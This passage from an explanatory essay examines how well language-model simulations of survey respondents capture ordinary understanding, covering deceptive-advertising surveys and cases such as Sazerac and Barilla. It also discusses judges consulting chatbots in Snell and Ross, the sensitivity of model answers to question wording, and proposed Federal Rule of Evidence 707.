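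A model's excess knowledge can make its personas too hard to mislead, but the model could also overestimate how gullible less educated people are and give a persona a false belief that real people don't have. It would then be portraying the group as outsiders imagine it. In an average, this error could partly hide the effect of excess knowledge by offsetting it.

### When models agree with one another

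Researchers sometimes run several models and treat their agreement as a sign that the answer is right. In *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026) tested five models on a survey of 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley. They chose this survey partly because many of its 25 questions were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen similar results.

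Several of the real developers' answers surprised the researchers. Among developers whose projects were meant to support democratic ideals, 68% said their products undermined those ideals. Political centrists cared least about ethical problems at work, while liberals and conservatives reported similar concerns. The simulated developers gave plausible answers, but none of the models reproduced the counterintuitive findings. The models also made similar errors, so their results were closer to one another than to the real survey.

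In principle, the survey could have been wrong rather than the models. A sample of 420 people answering on their phones has errors of its own, and Miklian and Hoelscher had commissioned the survey. But the agreement among five models adds little evidence that the survey was wrong, because they learned from much of the same writing about Silicon Valley.

Repeating a simulation may not reveal its errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study of attitudes to plant-based meat by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They generated 21 simulated datasets with three models and collected three samples of real people over three weeks. The simulations became good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. A judge who reran a simulation to check it could therefore get the same wrong answer again.

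Miklian and colleagues still think simulated surveys are useful for finding out what conventional wisdom predicts before talking to anyone. This could also be useful in law, because some tests of reasonableness may depend on what people assume is normal, and a model might describe those assumptions better than it describes what people do. The developers' survey did not test this, because its questions were about people's own work and views.

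### The conditions under which simulation worked

The best results for simulation come from studies that gave the model much more information or asked it for something easier.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each transcript to a model, which then answered questions from a long-running national survey as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, to measure how consistent their own answers were. The model's answers matched the participants' about 69% of the time, and the participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time. The headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

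Simulations based only on demographic details scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews added about 14 points. The interviews also narrowed the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups, the problem that Pew and Ratto found. An interview lets people explain themselves in their own words, which leaves fewer gaps for the model to fill with stereotypes. The result is hard to compare with the correlation of 0.20 for digital twins because the two studies used different questions and measures. General social attitudes are probably also easier to predict from a life story than reactions to a new experiment are.

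In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments and used the answers to predict 476 effects, such as how far reading a message changes people's opinions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained, so recall of published results cannot account for the success.

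Here the model had to predict only the average effect of each text on a national sample. A high correlation means that the texts it predicted would have larger effects tended to have them, but not that it predicted the size of those effects accurately or could predict which people would be affected. Such predictions are still useful for choosing which of several warnings to test on people, but much less useful for deciding whether a warning leaves 5% or 25% of readers misled.

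A third approach is to train the model on people's answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than established psychological models did. However, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, included Centaur in their test of reworded moral scenarios. The rewording weakened the match with people's answers, and they advise researchers to check Centaur again for each new experiment.

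Collecting interviews and training data also reduces the savings from simulation. A researcher who has spent two hours interviewing each of a thousand people could have shown them the advertisement and asked what it meant. The expense makes sense if the simulations will be reused for hundreds of later questions, so it might suit a regulator that reviews advertisements every week, but a party to a single lawsuit would usually do better to survey people directly.

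## Misleading advertisements and the share of consumers deceived

To find out whether an advertisement misleads people, a researcher shows it to them, asks what they take it to mean, and checks their answers against the facts. The researcher can't rely on asking them whether it misled them, because people who have been misled usually don't know it. Companies and their customers often pay for such surveys when they go to court.

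### How an advertising survey works

The researcher first chooses whom to survey, normally the people likely to buy the product. Lawyers can dispute who belongs in that group. In *Andrews v. Sazerac*, a New York case, customers complained that Sazerac had made a malt drink look like the whiskey version it sells under the same name, Southern Comfort. Their expert surveyed New Yorkers over 21 who had bought any alcoholic drink in the past year. As Tushnet (2026) reports in *Sazerac's attacks on plaintiffs' surveys about Southern Comfort malt fail to impress*, the company argued that only buyers of Southern Comfort drinks should count. The court accepted the wider group because Sazerac wants alcohol buyers in general to buy its products. The expert had also compared the whole sample with previous Southern Comfort buyers.

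The researcher then randomly assigns respondents to a test group, which sees the real advertisement, or a control group, which sees a version without the disputed claim. The control group accounts for people who give false answers for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as guessing, misreading the question, or already holding the false belief.

Arbel mentions a juice label with the words "made from natural fruit". Suppose the drink comes from real fruit, but a third of the bottle is water and added sugar. The phrase is true, but it misleads shoppers who take it to mean that the bottle contains only fruit. A researcher recruits 400 juice buyers and shows half of them the real label and the other half the same bottle with "fruit drink" in place of the phrase. Everyone says in their own words what they think is in the bottle, and two coders who don't know which label each person saw sort the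 answers into categories. The results in the table are invented.

| What the shopper thinks is in the bottle | Real label (200 people) | Control label (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but fruit | 76 (38%) | 26 (13%) |
| Fruit and other ingredients | 84 (42%) | 120 (60%) |
| Something else, or don't know | 40 (20%) | 54 (27%) |

Subtracting the control group's 13% from the test group's 38% gives an estimate that the phrase misleads 25% of shoppers. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 33%.

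The subtraction is conservative in one respect. Let g be the share of shoppers who would give the false answer without seeing the phrase, and let m be the share of the others whom the phrase persuades. If the phrase never corrects anybody's mistake, the test rate T and the control rate C are:

T = g + (1 − g)m and C = g, so T − C = (1 − g)m

The result includes only people whose belief changed because of the phrase. It excludes the 13% who would have thought the bottle was pure fruit anyway, even if the phrase made them more certain of it and more willing to pay.

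The result depends heavily on the control label. If the control also carries a picture of whole oranges, the subtraction removes any false belief that the picture causes, which is right when only the phrase is in dispute but wrong when the whole package is. A party that chooses a control also treats it, in effect, as harmless. In *Clemmons v. Flora Food US*, a buyer of plant butter objected to the words "Made With Olive Oil", and his expert used "With Olive Oil" as the control, describing it as a reasonable label without the problematic claim. The judge then found that no reasonable jury could conclude that the buyer had bought a product with the words "Made With" on it. His own expert had already treated the other wording as harmless, and he lost.

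### Why the commonest answer is not enough

Courts and regulators consider what share of the audience an advertisement misleads, and that share need not be a majority. The Federal Trade Commission can act when a practice misleads a significant minority. Under California law, as Judge Bybee (2019) explained in *Becerra v. Dr Pepper/Seven Up*, the test is whether a significant portion of the public, or of the consumers a company targets, could be misled while acting reasonably. In suits between competitors under the federal Lanham Act, deceiving a substantial number of consumers can be enough, even if that number is well below half.

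Tushnet, a law professor who blogs about false advertising, gives the reason for this rule in *“dishwasher safe” wasn’t too ambiguous to deceive where cutlery was top-rack only* (2026). Reasonable people vary in how much thought they give a purchase, and a rule based on whether a substantial number of them are deceived also protects those who are less careful.

A simulation that always gives the majority's answer would miss the misled shoppers here, as it would with the mouthwash. The most common answer in both groups is "fruit and other ingredients", so the subtraction gives zero, even though the phrase misleads a quarter of real shoppers.

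The simulation can also overestimate the share of consumers deceived. If five more people in the test group had said "nothing but fruit" instead of "fruit and other ingredients", the false answer would have been the most common, by 81 to 79. The simulated share deceived would then have risen from 0% to 100%, although the share of people giving the false answer would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points.

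### What repeated runs and personas can repair

Running the model many times helps only if its answers vary in the right proportions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each a single word, and p is the probability the model gives to the misled one. At temperature τ, the share of runs that produce the misled answer is:

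p^(1/τ) / [p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)]

If the model has correctly learned that 25% of shoppers are wrong about the juice, repeated runs give these results:

| Temperature | Share of runs with the misled answer |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 32% |

At a temperature of 1, repeated sampling recovers the true share only if p is right. GPT-4o repeated itself in Jang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that p can be close to zero even for an answer the model can identify as one some people would give. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy because it pushes the answers to every two-way question towards an even split. At 1.5, a harmless label that misleads 2% of people would appear to mislead 7%.

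Personas can fix this problem when the people who misunderstand a label share a trait that the prompt mentions. Suppose a fifth of shoppers never read ingredients lists, and a phrase on the label misleads 85% of them and 10% of everyone else, or 25% of shoppers overall. A model that gives each group's most common answer will count all of the first group as misled and none of the second. The resulting estimate of 20% is close enough to be useful.

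If we instead divide the same shoppers by age into two equal groups, and the phrase misleads 30% of the younger group and 20% of the older group, the overall share misled is again 25%. But the correct answer is still the most common one in both groups, so the simulated share is zero, however many personas the researcher writes. Most persona prompts describe age, sex, education and politics, but whether somebody reads the back of a bottle probably depends more on habit, hurry and interest in the product.

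Jang and colleagues got better results by asking the model directly for the percentage of misled shoppers, which avoids the majority problem. But a single estimate provides no individual answers for a coder to read, and it could be badly wrong about a label nobody has studied.

### From free text to ratings

Market researchers have found another way to get a realistic spread of answers. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested it on 57 surveys about ideas for new personal care products, in which a total of 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy the product. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, and the consultancy PyMC Labs, so they have an interest in cheaper consumer research. The surveys came from a company's own product development,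 so the results were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash personas based on the real participants, showed them an image of each product idea, and first asked for a number from 1 to 5. The models usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people had answered 4 or 5. On a measure that equals 1 when two distributions are identical (1 minus the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), GPT-4o scored 0.26 and Gemini 0.39.

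In the new method, the model writes a short statement in its own words about whether it would buy the product. A second program turns this statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The probability of each rating is proportional to the similarity between the model's statement and the reference statement for that rating. A lukewarm statement might count mostly as a 3, with some weight on 2 and 4. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements. The resulting distributions matched people's far better, scoring 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Gemini.

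Maier and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which products people liked more. Here the headline result is that the method reached about 90% of human test–retest reliability, a phrase that needs some unpacking. Nobody took a survey twice. The researchers split each survey's participants at random into two halves, calculated the average rating in each half, and measured how well the 57 averages from one half correlated with those from the other. They repeated this 2,000 times. The result is a ceiling, since a model can hardly be expected to predict a group of people better than another group of the same people can. The score is:

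correlation between model and people ÷ correlation between people and people

If the two halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a model that correlated with people at 0.63 would score 90%. This score does not mean the model gave the right answer for 90% of people.

The ceiling matters here because people barely distinguished between the products. The 57 average ratings had a mean of about 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so even two groups of real people would rank the products somewhat differently. It is impressive that the models found a signal in such similar averages. A conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys scored 65% on the rest, while the new method scored 88% without training on any of them. But the simulated averages were much further apart than the real ones, because the models gave unattractive products lower ratings than people did. As in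 Arbel's experiments, the models predicted the direction of differences better than the actual levels.

A simulation can match the spread of people's ratings and still rank products poorly. When the researchers removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompt, its distributions matched people's even more closely, at 0.91, but its ability to rank the products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. Without a persona, Gemini gave high ratings to nearly everything, as people did, but its ratings depended too little on the product. Similarly, a simulation of misleading labels could estimate that every label misleads about a quarter of shoppers and be right on average, yet fail to distinguish misleading labels from honest ones.

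### Buying and believing

A person's intention to buy a product is different from a false belief about it. Someone who knows that a juice contains added sugar may buy it because it is cheap, and someone who thinks it is pure fruit may not buy it because they dislike orange juice. Two labels could therefore produce identical purchase ratings even if one misleads four times as many people.

Purchase intent has no correct answer either, so a model's excess knowledge does less harm there than it would with the sunflower oil label. Maier and colleagues noticed that the models' written comments were far more detailed than people's and raised specific concerns about the products. A company developing a toothpaste would welcome that detail, but in a deception survey it would suggest that the simulated shoppers were reading the label more carefully than real ones do.

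The method would also need careful adapting. Its reference statements for a purchase range from reluctance to enthusiasm, but for the juice they would have to separate "this contains added sugar" from "this contains no added sugar". Human coders would easily tell these two sentences apart, but embeddings often place sentences that share nearly all their words close together.

The method looks better suited to testing whether a claim is material, which depends on what people would choose. In *Andrews v. Sazerac*, the plaintiffs' expert tested materiality by asking people to choose between a drink containing whiskey and one without it. Another expert ran a conjoint survey, in which people choose among products that differ in price and several features, so that the researcher can estimate what each feature is worth to them. Tushnet reports the survey's finding that the market price of the malt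 drink would have been at least 8.8% lower without the deceptive label. Questions like these are much closer to what Maier and colleagues asked.

Their study, like Arbel's experiments and the Duke survey, did not measure false beliefs. A direct test would show the same pairs of labels to people and to simulated shoppers, subtract each group's control rate, and compare the results label by label. It should include labels that mislead hardly anyone, to catch a simulation that always finds some deception.

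Trademark disputes would need a separate test. Landslide's *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (2023) lists them with comparative advertising and other misrepresentations as cases in which surveys can help. In trademark disputes, the false belief is about who makes a product or which product it is, and a model may know too much about brands to make that mistake. One of the Sazerac plaintiffs testified that he had bought the malt drink four times and mistaken it for the whiskey version every time. A model that has read about both versions may not represent him well.

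### How courts treat surveys of real people

Even an accurate percentage may not decide a case. Shana Becerra sued the maker of Diet Dr Pepper, arguing that the word "diet" promised that the drink would help people lose weight, or at least not gain it, and that its artificial sweetener was likely to cause weight gain. Her complaint summarised a survey of 400 soft-drink consumers in California and 400 nationwide. Of the Californians, 12.5% expected diet soft drinks to help them lose weight, and 63.3% expected the drinks to help maintain their weight or not affect it.

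A federal appeal court upheld the dismissal of Becerra's case in December 2019, before any trial. At that stage the judges had to accept her account of the survey as true. Judge Bybee still concluded that reasonable consumers understand "diet" as a comparison with the calories in the regular version, and that the survey did not address this understanding.

The survey had weaknesses, but Bybee's reasoning did not depend on them. The 63.3% combines people who expected some benefit with people who expected no effect. The opinion mentions no control group, and people might well expect the same of a drink labelled "sugar-free". Bybee worked out the meaning of "diet" from dictionaries and ordinary usage, and held that a label is not deceptive just because some consumers interpret it unreasonably. On that approach, a simulation that exactly reproduced the survey's results would also have failed.

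Other surveys fail because of the way the question is asked. Buyers of KIND snack bars sued over the words "All Natural", and their expert asked people whether they would expect a product with that label to contain artificial and synthetic ingredients, not to contain them, or neither. According to Hogan Lovells' *Asking the wrong questions*, 86.4% chose "will NOT contain", and the court rejected the survey as biased and misleading. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, recounted that the trial judge ruled for KIND because the buyers had not established how a reasonable consumer would understand the phrase.

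The same thing happened in *Sinatro v. Barilla*, which a federal court in California decided on 30 September 2026. Barilla's boxes carried the words "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta", although the company made the pasta in Iowa and New York. The buyers' expert asked whether the phrase communicates that the ingredients come from Italy, and 57% said it does. Barilla's expert repeated the survey with five possible meanings instead of one. As Tushnet (2026) reports in *consumer false advertising plaintiffs can't use surveys the way competitors can*, 84% said the phrase means the brand is the most popular in Italy, and 42.3% said it means the ingredients are Italian (people could choose both).

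Barilla's expert then removed respondents he considered inattentive or confused. Removing those who thought a "non-GMO" label means a product is gluten-free reduced the 42.3% to 34.2%, and removing those who thought the phrase means Barilla is Italy's oldest pasta producer reduced it to 27.5%. Tushnet objects that this amounts to declaring actual consumers unreasonable, and adds that even the lowest figure would be more than enough for a competitor suing under the Lanham Act.

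Judge Ajay Krishnan ruled for Barilla without a trial. According to il Giornale's *Barilla vince la class action relativa all’etichetta ingannevole* (2026), he excluded the buyers' survey because he found that it steered people towards one interpretation and gave them no way to choose another. Without the survey, he saw no basis for finding that the phrase was likely to deceive shoppers. Under the rule he applied, a company can't excuse an unambiguously deceptive front label by correcting it on the side of the box. But if reasonable consumers would need more information to know what the front means, the court also considers the side, and the side of Barilla's boxes said that the pasta was made in the USA.

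Tushnet's complaint about this rule seems fair. A label can deceive a large share of its audience because it has two meanings, and treating it as ambiguous then requires everyone to read the small print, including people who saw no need to. But the 57% figure was a poor measure of that share, since adding four more options reduced it by nearly 15 points. As Tushnet reports them, neither expert's figure subtracts a control rate, and some shoppers would surely think pasta with the name Barilla was Italian whatever else was on the box.

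Few language models would say that "non-GMO" means gluten-free. A sample of simulated shoppers would therefore resemble the respondents who remained after Barilla's expert removed the confused ones, and a defendant would have good reason to prefer the simulated sample.

Courts admit imperfect surveys. In *Andrews v. Sazerac*, decided the day before the Barilla decision, Sazerac objected that the picture of the bottle was blurry, that respondents only imagined being in a shop, and that one answer was longer than the others, which invited people to choose it. The court left these objections to the jury. It also thought the buyers had enough evidence without a survey, since the two bottles looked almost the same and Sazerac's employees had written emails suggesting that customers might confuse them. Simulated shoppers would face most of the same objections. Asking 10,000 personas the Barilla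 buyers' question would not have made it any less leading.

### Pretesting a survey on a model

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, 2026), three economists at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, propose that lawyers and experts test questions on respondents simulated by language models before running the real survey. The tests would help them find unclear or leading wording and see how much the results depend on the survey's design. They think this could partly replace pilot studies, which are small trial runs with real people. They do not propose offering the simulated answers as evidence.

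Their firm has a commercial interest in this division of labour. Brattle supplies expert witnesses, and Giri designs consumer surveys for litigation. Cheap pretests would make those surveys easier to sell, but simulated respondents would compete with them if courts accepted the simulations as evidence. This interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the proposal is more cautious than much of what sellers of simulated polls promise. The economists also acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether simulated answers preserve, distort or amplify the biases in human surveys, such as people's tendency to overstate their virtues. They are running a study of that bias.

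The most convincing use of a model is checking the wording of survey questions. Asking a model to criticise the question put to Barilla buyers might well have revealed that the question offered only one meaning, and the expert could have added others before paying anyone to answer. This use doesn't require simulated shoppers, and the expert can check the criticism by reading the question.

Weemaes and colleagues also suggest using simulated samples for small or hard-to-reach populations, to see whether differences between subgroups are likely to show up. This is riskier, since Ratto found that models rarely identified which groups differed most.

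Pretesting could also make it easier to rig a survey. A lawyer who can try fifty versions of a question in an afternoon can choose the one that produces the highest or lowest rate of deception, then pay to survey real people with only that version. The other side would see only that survey. Lawyers could do this with pilot studies too, but the expense limits how many versions they try.

The majority problem could do the most damage when a client uses a pretest to decide whether to commission a survey. If the pretest finds nobody misled by the juice label, the client may drop a sound claim, and without a human survey nobody will discover the mistake.

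## Judges who ask chatbots what ordinary people think

A few American judges have asked chatbots questions and published the answers in their opinions. They typed in a question and read the reply, much as they might look up a word in a dictionary, and none of them built a sample of simulated respondents.

### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's back yard, and a girl later hurt herself on it. Her father sued Snell, whose insurer refused to defend him. The policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping", which it did not define. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer without deciding what the word means. It relied instead on Snell's insurance application, which said he did not build or erect recreational equipment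 and which Alabama law treats as part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about his struggle to define "landscaping". Some dictionary definitions seemed to exclude garden paths, and others seemed to exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of a basement. When he looked at photographs of Snell's work, he felt that it was not landscaping but could not say why. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. It replied that landscaping means altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and its examples included paths, fences and water features.

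Newsom next asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was that it can be. Bard's was that it depends on how broadly one defines landscaping and is a matter of opinion. Newsom concluded from these answers that Snell's work "just might be" landscaping.

The answers had no effect on the outcome, since Newsom voted against Snell. He proposed only that judges consider using models alongside dictionaries and their other tools. On reflection, he thought the general question was the proper one, because a model should help show how people use a word and the judge should then apply it. That use is more cautious but less helpful, because Newsom already had several definitions and the parties disagreed about whether the word covers a trampoline.

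He returned to the idea later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, which depended on whether someone threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he again asked models for the phrase's ordinary meaning and described them as a possible "auxiliary" to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

### A dog in a hot car

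*Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) concerned a question of fact rather than the meaning of a word. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes with the windows open three to five inches. It was 98°F (37°C) outside. Firefighters freed the dog before Ross returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature in the car and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon looked fine. The prosecution argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. Two of the three appeal judges held that common knowledge could not make up for the missing evidence, and ordered an acquittal.

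Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and used ChatGPT to examine what he had called common knowledge. He asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for that long, at that temperature, with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT replied that it is very harmful. He then described an older case in which the court had overturned a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25°F. This time ChatGPT answered, in effect, that it depends. Deahl thought the contrast matched his own common sense.

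The majority responded in a footnote by asking ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case. The court had held in that case that a jury could not rely on common sense to find that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated that such a car would have been worth $3,000 to $5,000. The majority was arguing that ChatGPT can give a confident answer about a fact that the court would still require someone to prove. Deahl then asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and ChatGPT replied that this depended on its mileage, condition and other factors. Each side got an answer that suited its argument by asking a different question about the same car.

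Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could also name the forty-first element in the periodic table. He relied on the weaker inference that a belief's truth is slight evidence that it is common knowledge, while its falsity is strong evidence that it is not.

This seems right, but it leaves the chatbot little to contribute. Deahl asked a question better suited to a vet. To learn about common knowledge, he could have asked what percentage of adults would expect the dog to suffer. He also left out facts the judges disputed, including whether a tree shaded the car. The answer he got carried no weight in the result, and he called it "color commentary".

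Judge Howard, who joined the majority, approved of both sides' queries because nobody had delegated the decision to a machine. He was more concerned about confidentiality. A company may store what a judge types and train on it, so a detailed question could reveal a decision before the court announces it. He saw no such danger in *Ross*, where the questions were general. But a judge who mentioned the shade and the dog's condition to get a more relevant answer would also make the question easier to trace to the case.

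### From ordinary writing to ordinary understanding

Newsom's main argument for consulting models starts from the rule that courts give words their ordinary meaning unless a text signals a technical one. Models train on a huge amount of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads (he cites more than 400 billion words for one OpenAI model), and learn from it how people use words in context. He concludes that a model's answer about what a word means is evidence of how ordinary people use it.

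Even if the law should follow ordinary understanding, the writing that chatbots learn from is an uneven sample of the public. Newsom acknowledged that people in poorer communities may write less online. He also tried the word "toboggan", which can mean a knitted cap in the South and Midlands of the United States. His dictionary listed the cap, but ChatGPT mentioned only the sled. In a dispute between two Southerners, the dictionary would have been the better guide. The simulated shoppers who all give the majority's reading of a label have the same weakness.

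The claim that models learn patterns in how people use words is the hardest to doubt, because models easily distinguish a bat in an attic from a bat in a baseball player's hands.

The conclusion doesn't follow from this, however, because using a word well is a different skill from describing how other people use it. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a model asked for a word's meaning probably imitates what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, rather than surveying how people use it. The answers in *Snell* are consistent with this. Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition of landscaping, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's and Bard's definitions both include the words "the visible features of an area of land", so Newsom may have consulted much the same definition three times.

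A model that only summarises other people's definitions could still be useful if its answers matched what people think. Researchers can test that directly.

### Nine ways to ask one question

Purushothama and colleagues describe two earlier experiments. Jonathan Choi used a model to paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times, and found that the answers depended considerably on the wording. Brandon Waldon and co-authors made small edits to Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint, and easily got models to give the opposite answers. Both results leave some room for doubt, because some of Choi's paraphrases changed the wording substantially and Waldon's team was deliberately looking for edits that would reverse the answers.

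For their own experiment, Purushothama and colleagues used 138 insurance disputes that Waldon and other co-authors had written for an earlier study. In that study, 1,338 American native English speakers judged whether the policy covered the loss, with about 30 judgments per dispute. In the new experiment, 15 models judged the same disputes, with the question worded nine ways. One wording ended "yes or no?" and another "no or yes?". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was, or was not, covered, and two offered the answers as options A and B in different orders.

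A model gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. But the models failed in different ways, as the table shows for the smallest instruction-tuned model and for GPT-4. The last column gives the calculated results for coin tosses.

| Wordings that gave the model's more common judgment | Llama 1B (disputes) | GPT-4 (disputes) | Coin tosses (disputes) |
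|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 129 | 4 | 68 |
| 6 of 9 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 7 of 9 | 0 | 57 | 19 |
| 8 of 9 | 0 | 63 | 5 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

The small model's results look like those of a program that ignores the dispute. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A would find the policyholder covered under five of the wordings and not covered under the other four. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of its inconsistency may come from questions that would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Removing the four most troublesome wordings helped, but across all the models, judgments under the remaining five were still unanimous only 33% of the time.

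The wording also affected how well the models matched people. With the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered, and those of the largest instruction-tuned Llama model accounted for 52%. With one of the other wordings, the Llama model tended to give coverage a higher probability when fewer people thought the policyholder was covered.

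At its best, GPT-4 predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for a rule that always answers "covered". The 83% overstates how well GPT-4 would do for a judge with a new dispute, because the researchers used people's answers, which the judge wouldn't have, to decide how high GPT-4's probability had to be to count as a "yes". In one dispute GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked through the floor, and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability, but only 17% of people thought the leak was covered.

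### What defenders of the method can reply

One reply is that 83% may be better than judges manage. Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and lay people on disputes from real cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority 78% of the time, and Martínez concluded that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Comparing models with judges makes sense if a judge would otherwise rely on intuition. Purushothama and colleagues object that judges still shouldn't take a tool's answers at face value when it is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when.

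In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested agreement with courts instead. Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether legal texts in eight federal appeals cases were ambiguous, and its assessments differed from the court's half the time. That is no better than chance, but eight cases is a small sample. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary understanding, because a model could disagree with judges by being closer to the public.

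Another reply is that some evaluation methods exaggerate models' sensitivity to wording, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity disappears when a second model judges the answers' meaning. This objection could apply to Purushothama and colleagues, who scored the probability of the first word of each answer. But they checked this method by hand against the models' written answers and found it more robust.

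The best reply is that models have improved. A follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not match people's judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and that their answers correlate somewhat with people's, though these models can still give implausible answers. Sensitivity to wording therefore seems to be fading, but the mismatch with people remains. More consistent answers could make that mismatch harder to notice, because rephrasing the question would no longer expose it.

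Improvement of this kind also does little to support Newsom's argument as he stated it. Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test whether training on large amounts of ordinary writing is enough, so they mostly chose models with little training beyond that. If models need much more training to give stable answers, their training on ordinary writing does not by itself explain why a judge should trust them.

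### Disclosure and the right to rerun

Judges can look for a convenient answer by rewording their question to a model, which is easier than searching dictionaries for a convenient definition. Somebody who tried all nine wordings on GPT-4 could have obtained either answer in 133 of the 138 disputes. This weakens the supporters' argument, described in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), that models could limit judges' freedom to choose whichever dictionary suits them.

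As a safeguard, Newsom published his questions and the full replies in an appendix, and recommended trying several wordings and models and reporting the range of results. He also suggested asking the same question many times and counting the answers. These steps would help only if judges report every attempt, because readers cannot tell from a single published question how many others the judge discarded.

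The losing side also needs to be able to rerun the question, which requires the model's exact version and settings. Newsom and Deahl named only "ChatGPT", and Google had replaced Bard by the time Newsom's opinion appeared. Both judges ran their queries themselves, apparently without inviting the parties to respond. Scher argues that relying on a model may amount to an improper *ex parte* communication, which is one a judge has about a case without the parties.

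*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on missing contract terms, proposes a more orderly process in which the parties introduce a model's output as evidence and contest it, and the judge weighs it in a reasoned opinion that the loser can appeal. This is partly to secure public acceptance, since people expect legal interpretation to come from human judgment.

Arbel wants judges to check their intuitions against simulated members of the public before ruling on what ordinary consumers would understand. He calls the tool a possible "dictionary for reasonableness judgments". A judge could depart from the simulated view but would have to justify it. An error in the simulation could therefore become the baseline. For example, a judge who agreed with the public that Steve had consented in the reward points case would have had to justify departing from the models.

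Arbel also draws an analogy with court-appointed experts, which suggests stricter procedures than the dictionary analogy does. Judges consult dictionaries without telling anyone, but under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a court-appointed expert must disclose any findings to the parties, and either side may question the expert under oath. The expert analogy fits better, because a simulation's result depends on choices about personas, wording and model that the parties may want to challenge. They could question the person who ran the simulation and run their own versions, though they couldn't cross-examine the model itself.

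### Proposed Rule 707

Federal courts have no special rule for evidence from language models yet. When an expert witness relies on a model, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. Proposed Rule 707 would extend the same requirements to model output that a party offers without an expert, for example through an employee who typed in the question.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that it did not recommend action for now and would study a revised draft. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) mentions a small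 conference on the draft planned for autumn 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

Commenters disagreed about whether courts need the rule. LexVisio reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts can handle computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

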